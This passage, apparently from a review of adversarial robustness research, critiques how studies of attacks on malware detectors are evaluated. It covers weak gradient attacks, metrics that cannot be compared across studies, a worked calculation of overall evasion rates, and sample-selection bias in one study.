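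These applied studies mostly use weaker attacks than the tests on standard image classifiers. The longest gradient attack on any adversarially trained detector here ran for 100 steps, compared with at least 1,000 in the most thorough tests on image classifiers.

The studies also measure different things, which makes their results hard to compare. The 50% that a constant answer earns in the image tests has no equivalent in the fooling ratio, which would be zero for a classifier that always gave the same answer. Attack success rates usually leave out inputs that the detector misses without any attack. If a detector catches 80% of unaltered malware and 5% of attacks on those programs succeed, the share of all malware that gets through is

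$$1 - 0.80 \times 0.95 = 24\%$$

Li, Akil and Bertino counted only programs that all nine of their detectors caught before the attack, which left just 54 in one case. This makes the comparison between detectors fair, but it keeps only the most recognisable malware, so the attack success rates are probably too low for malware in general.
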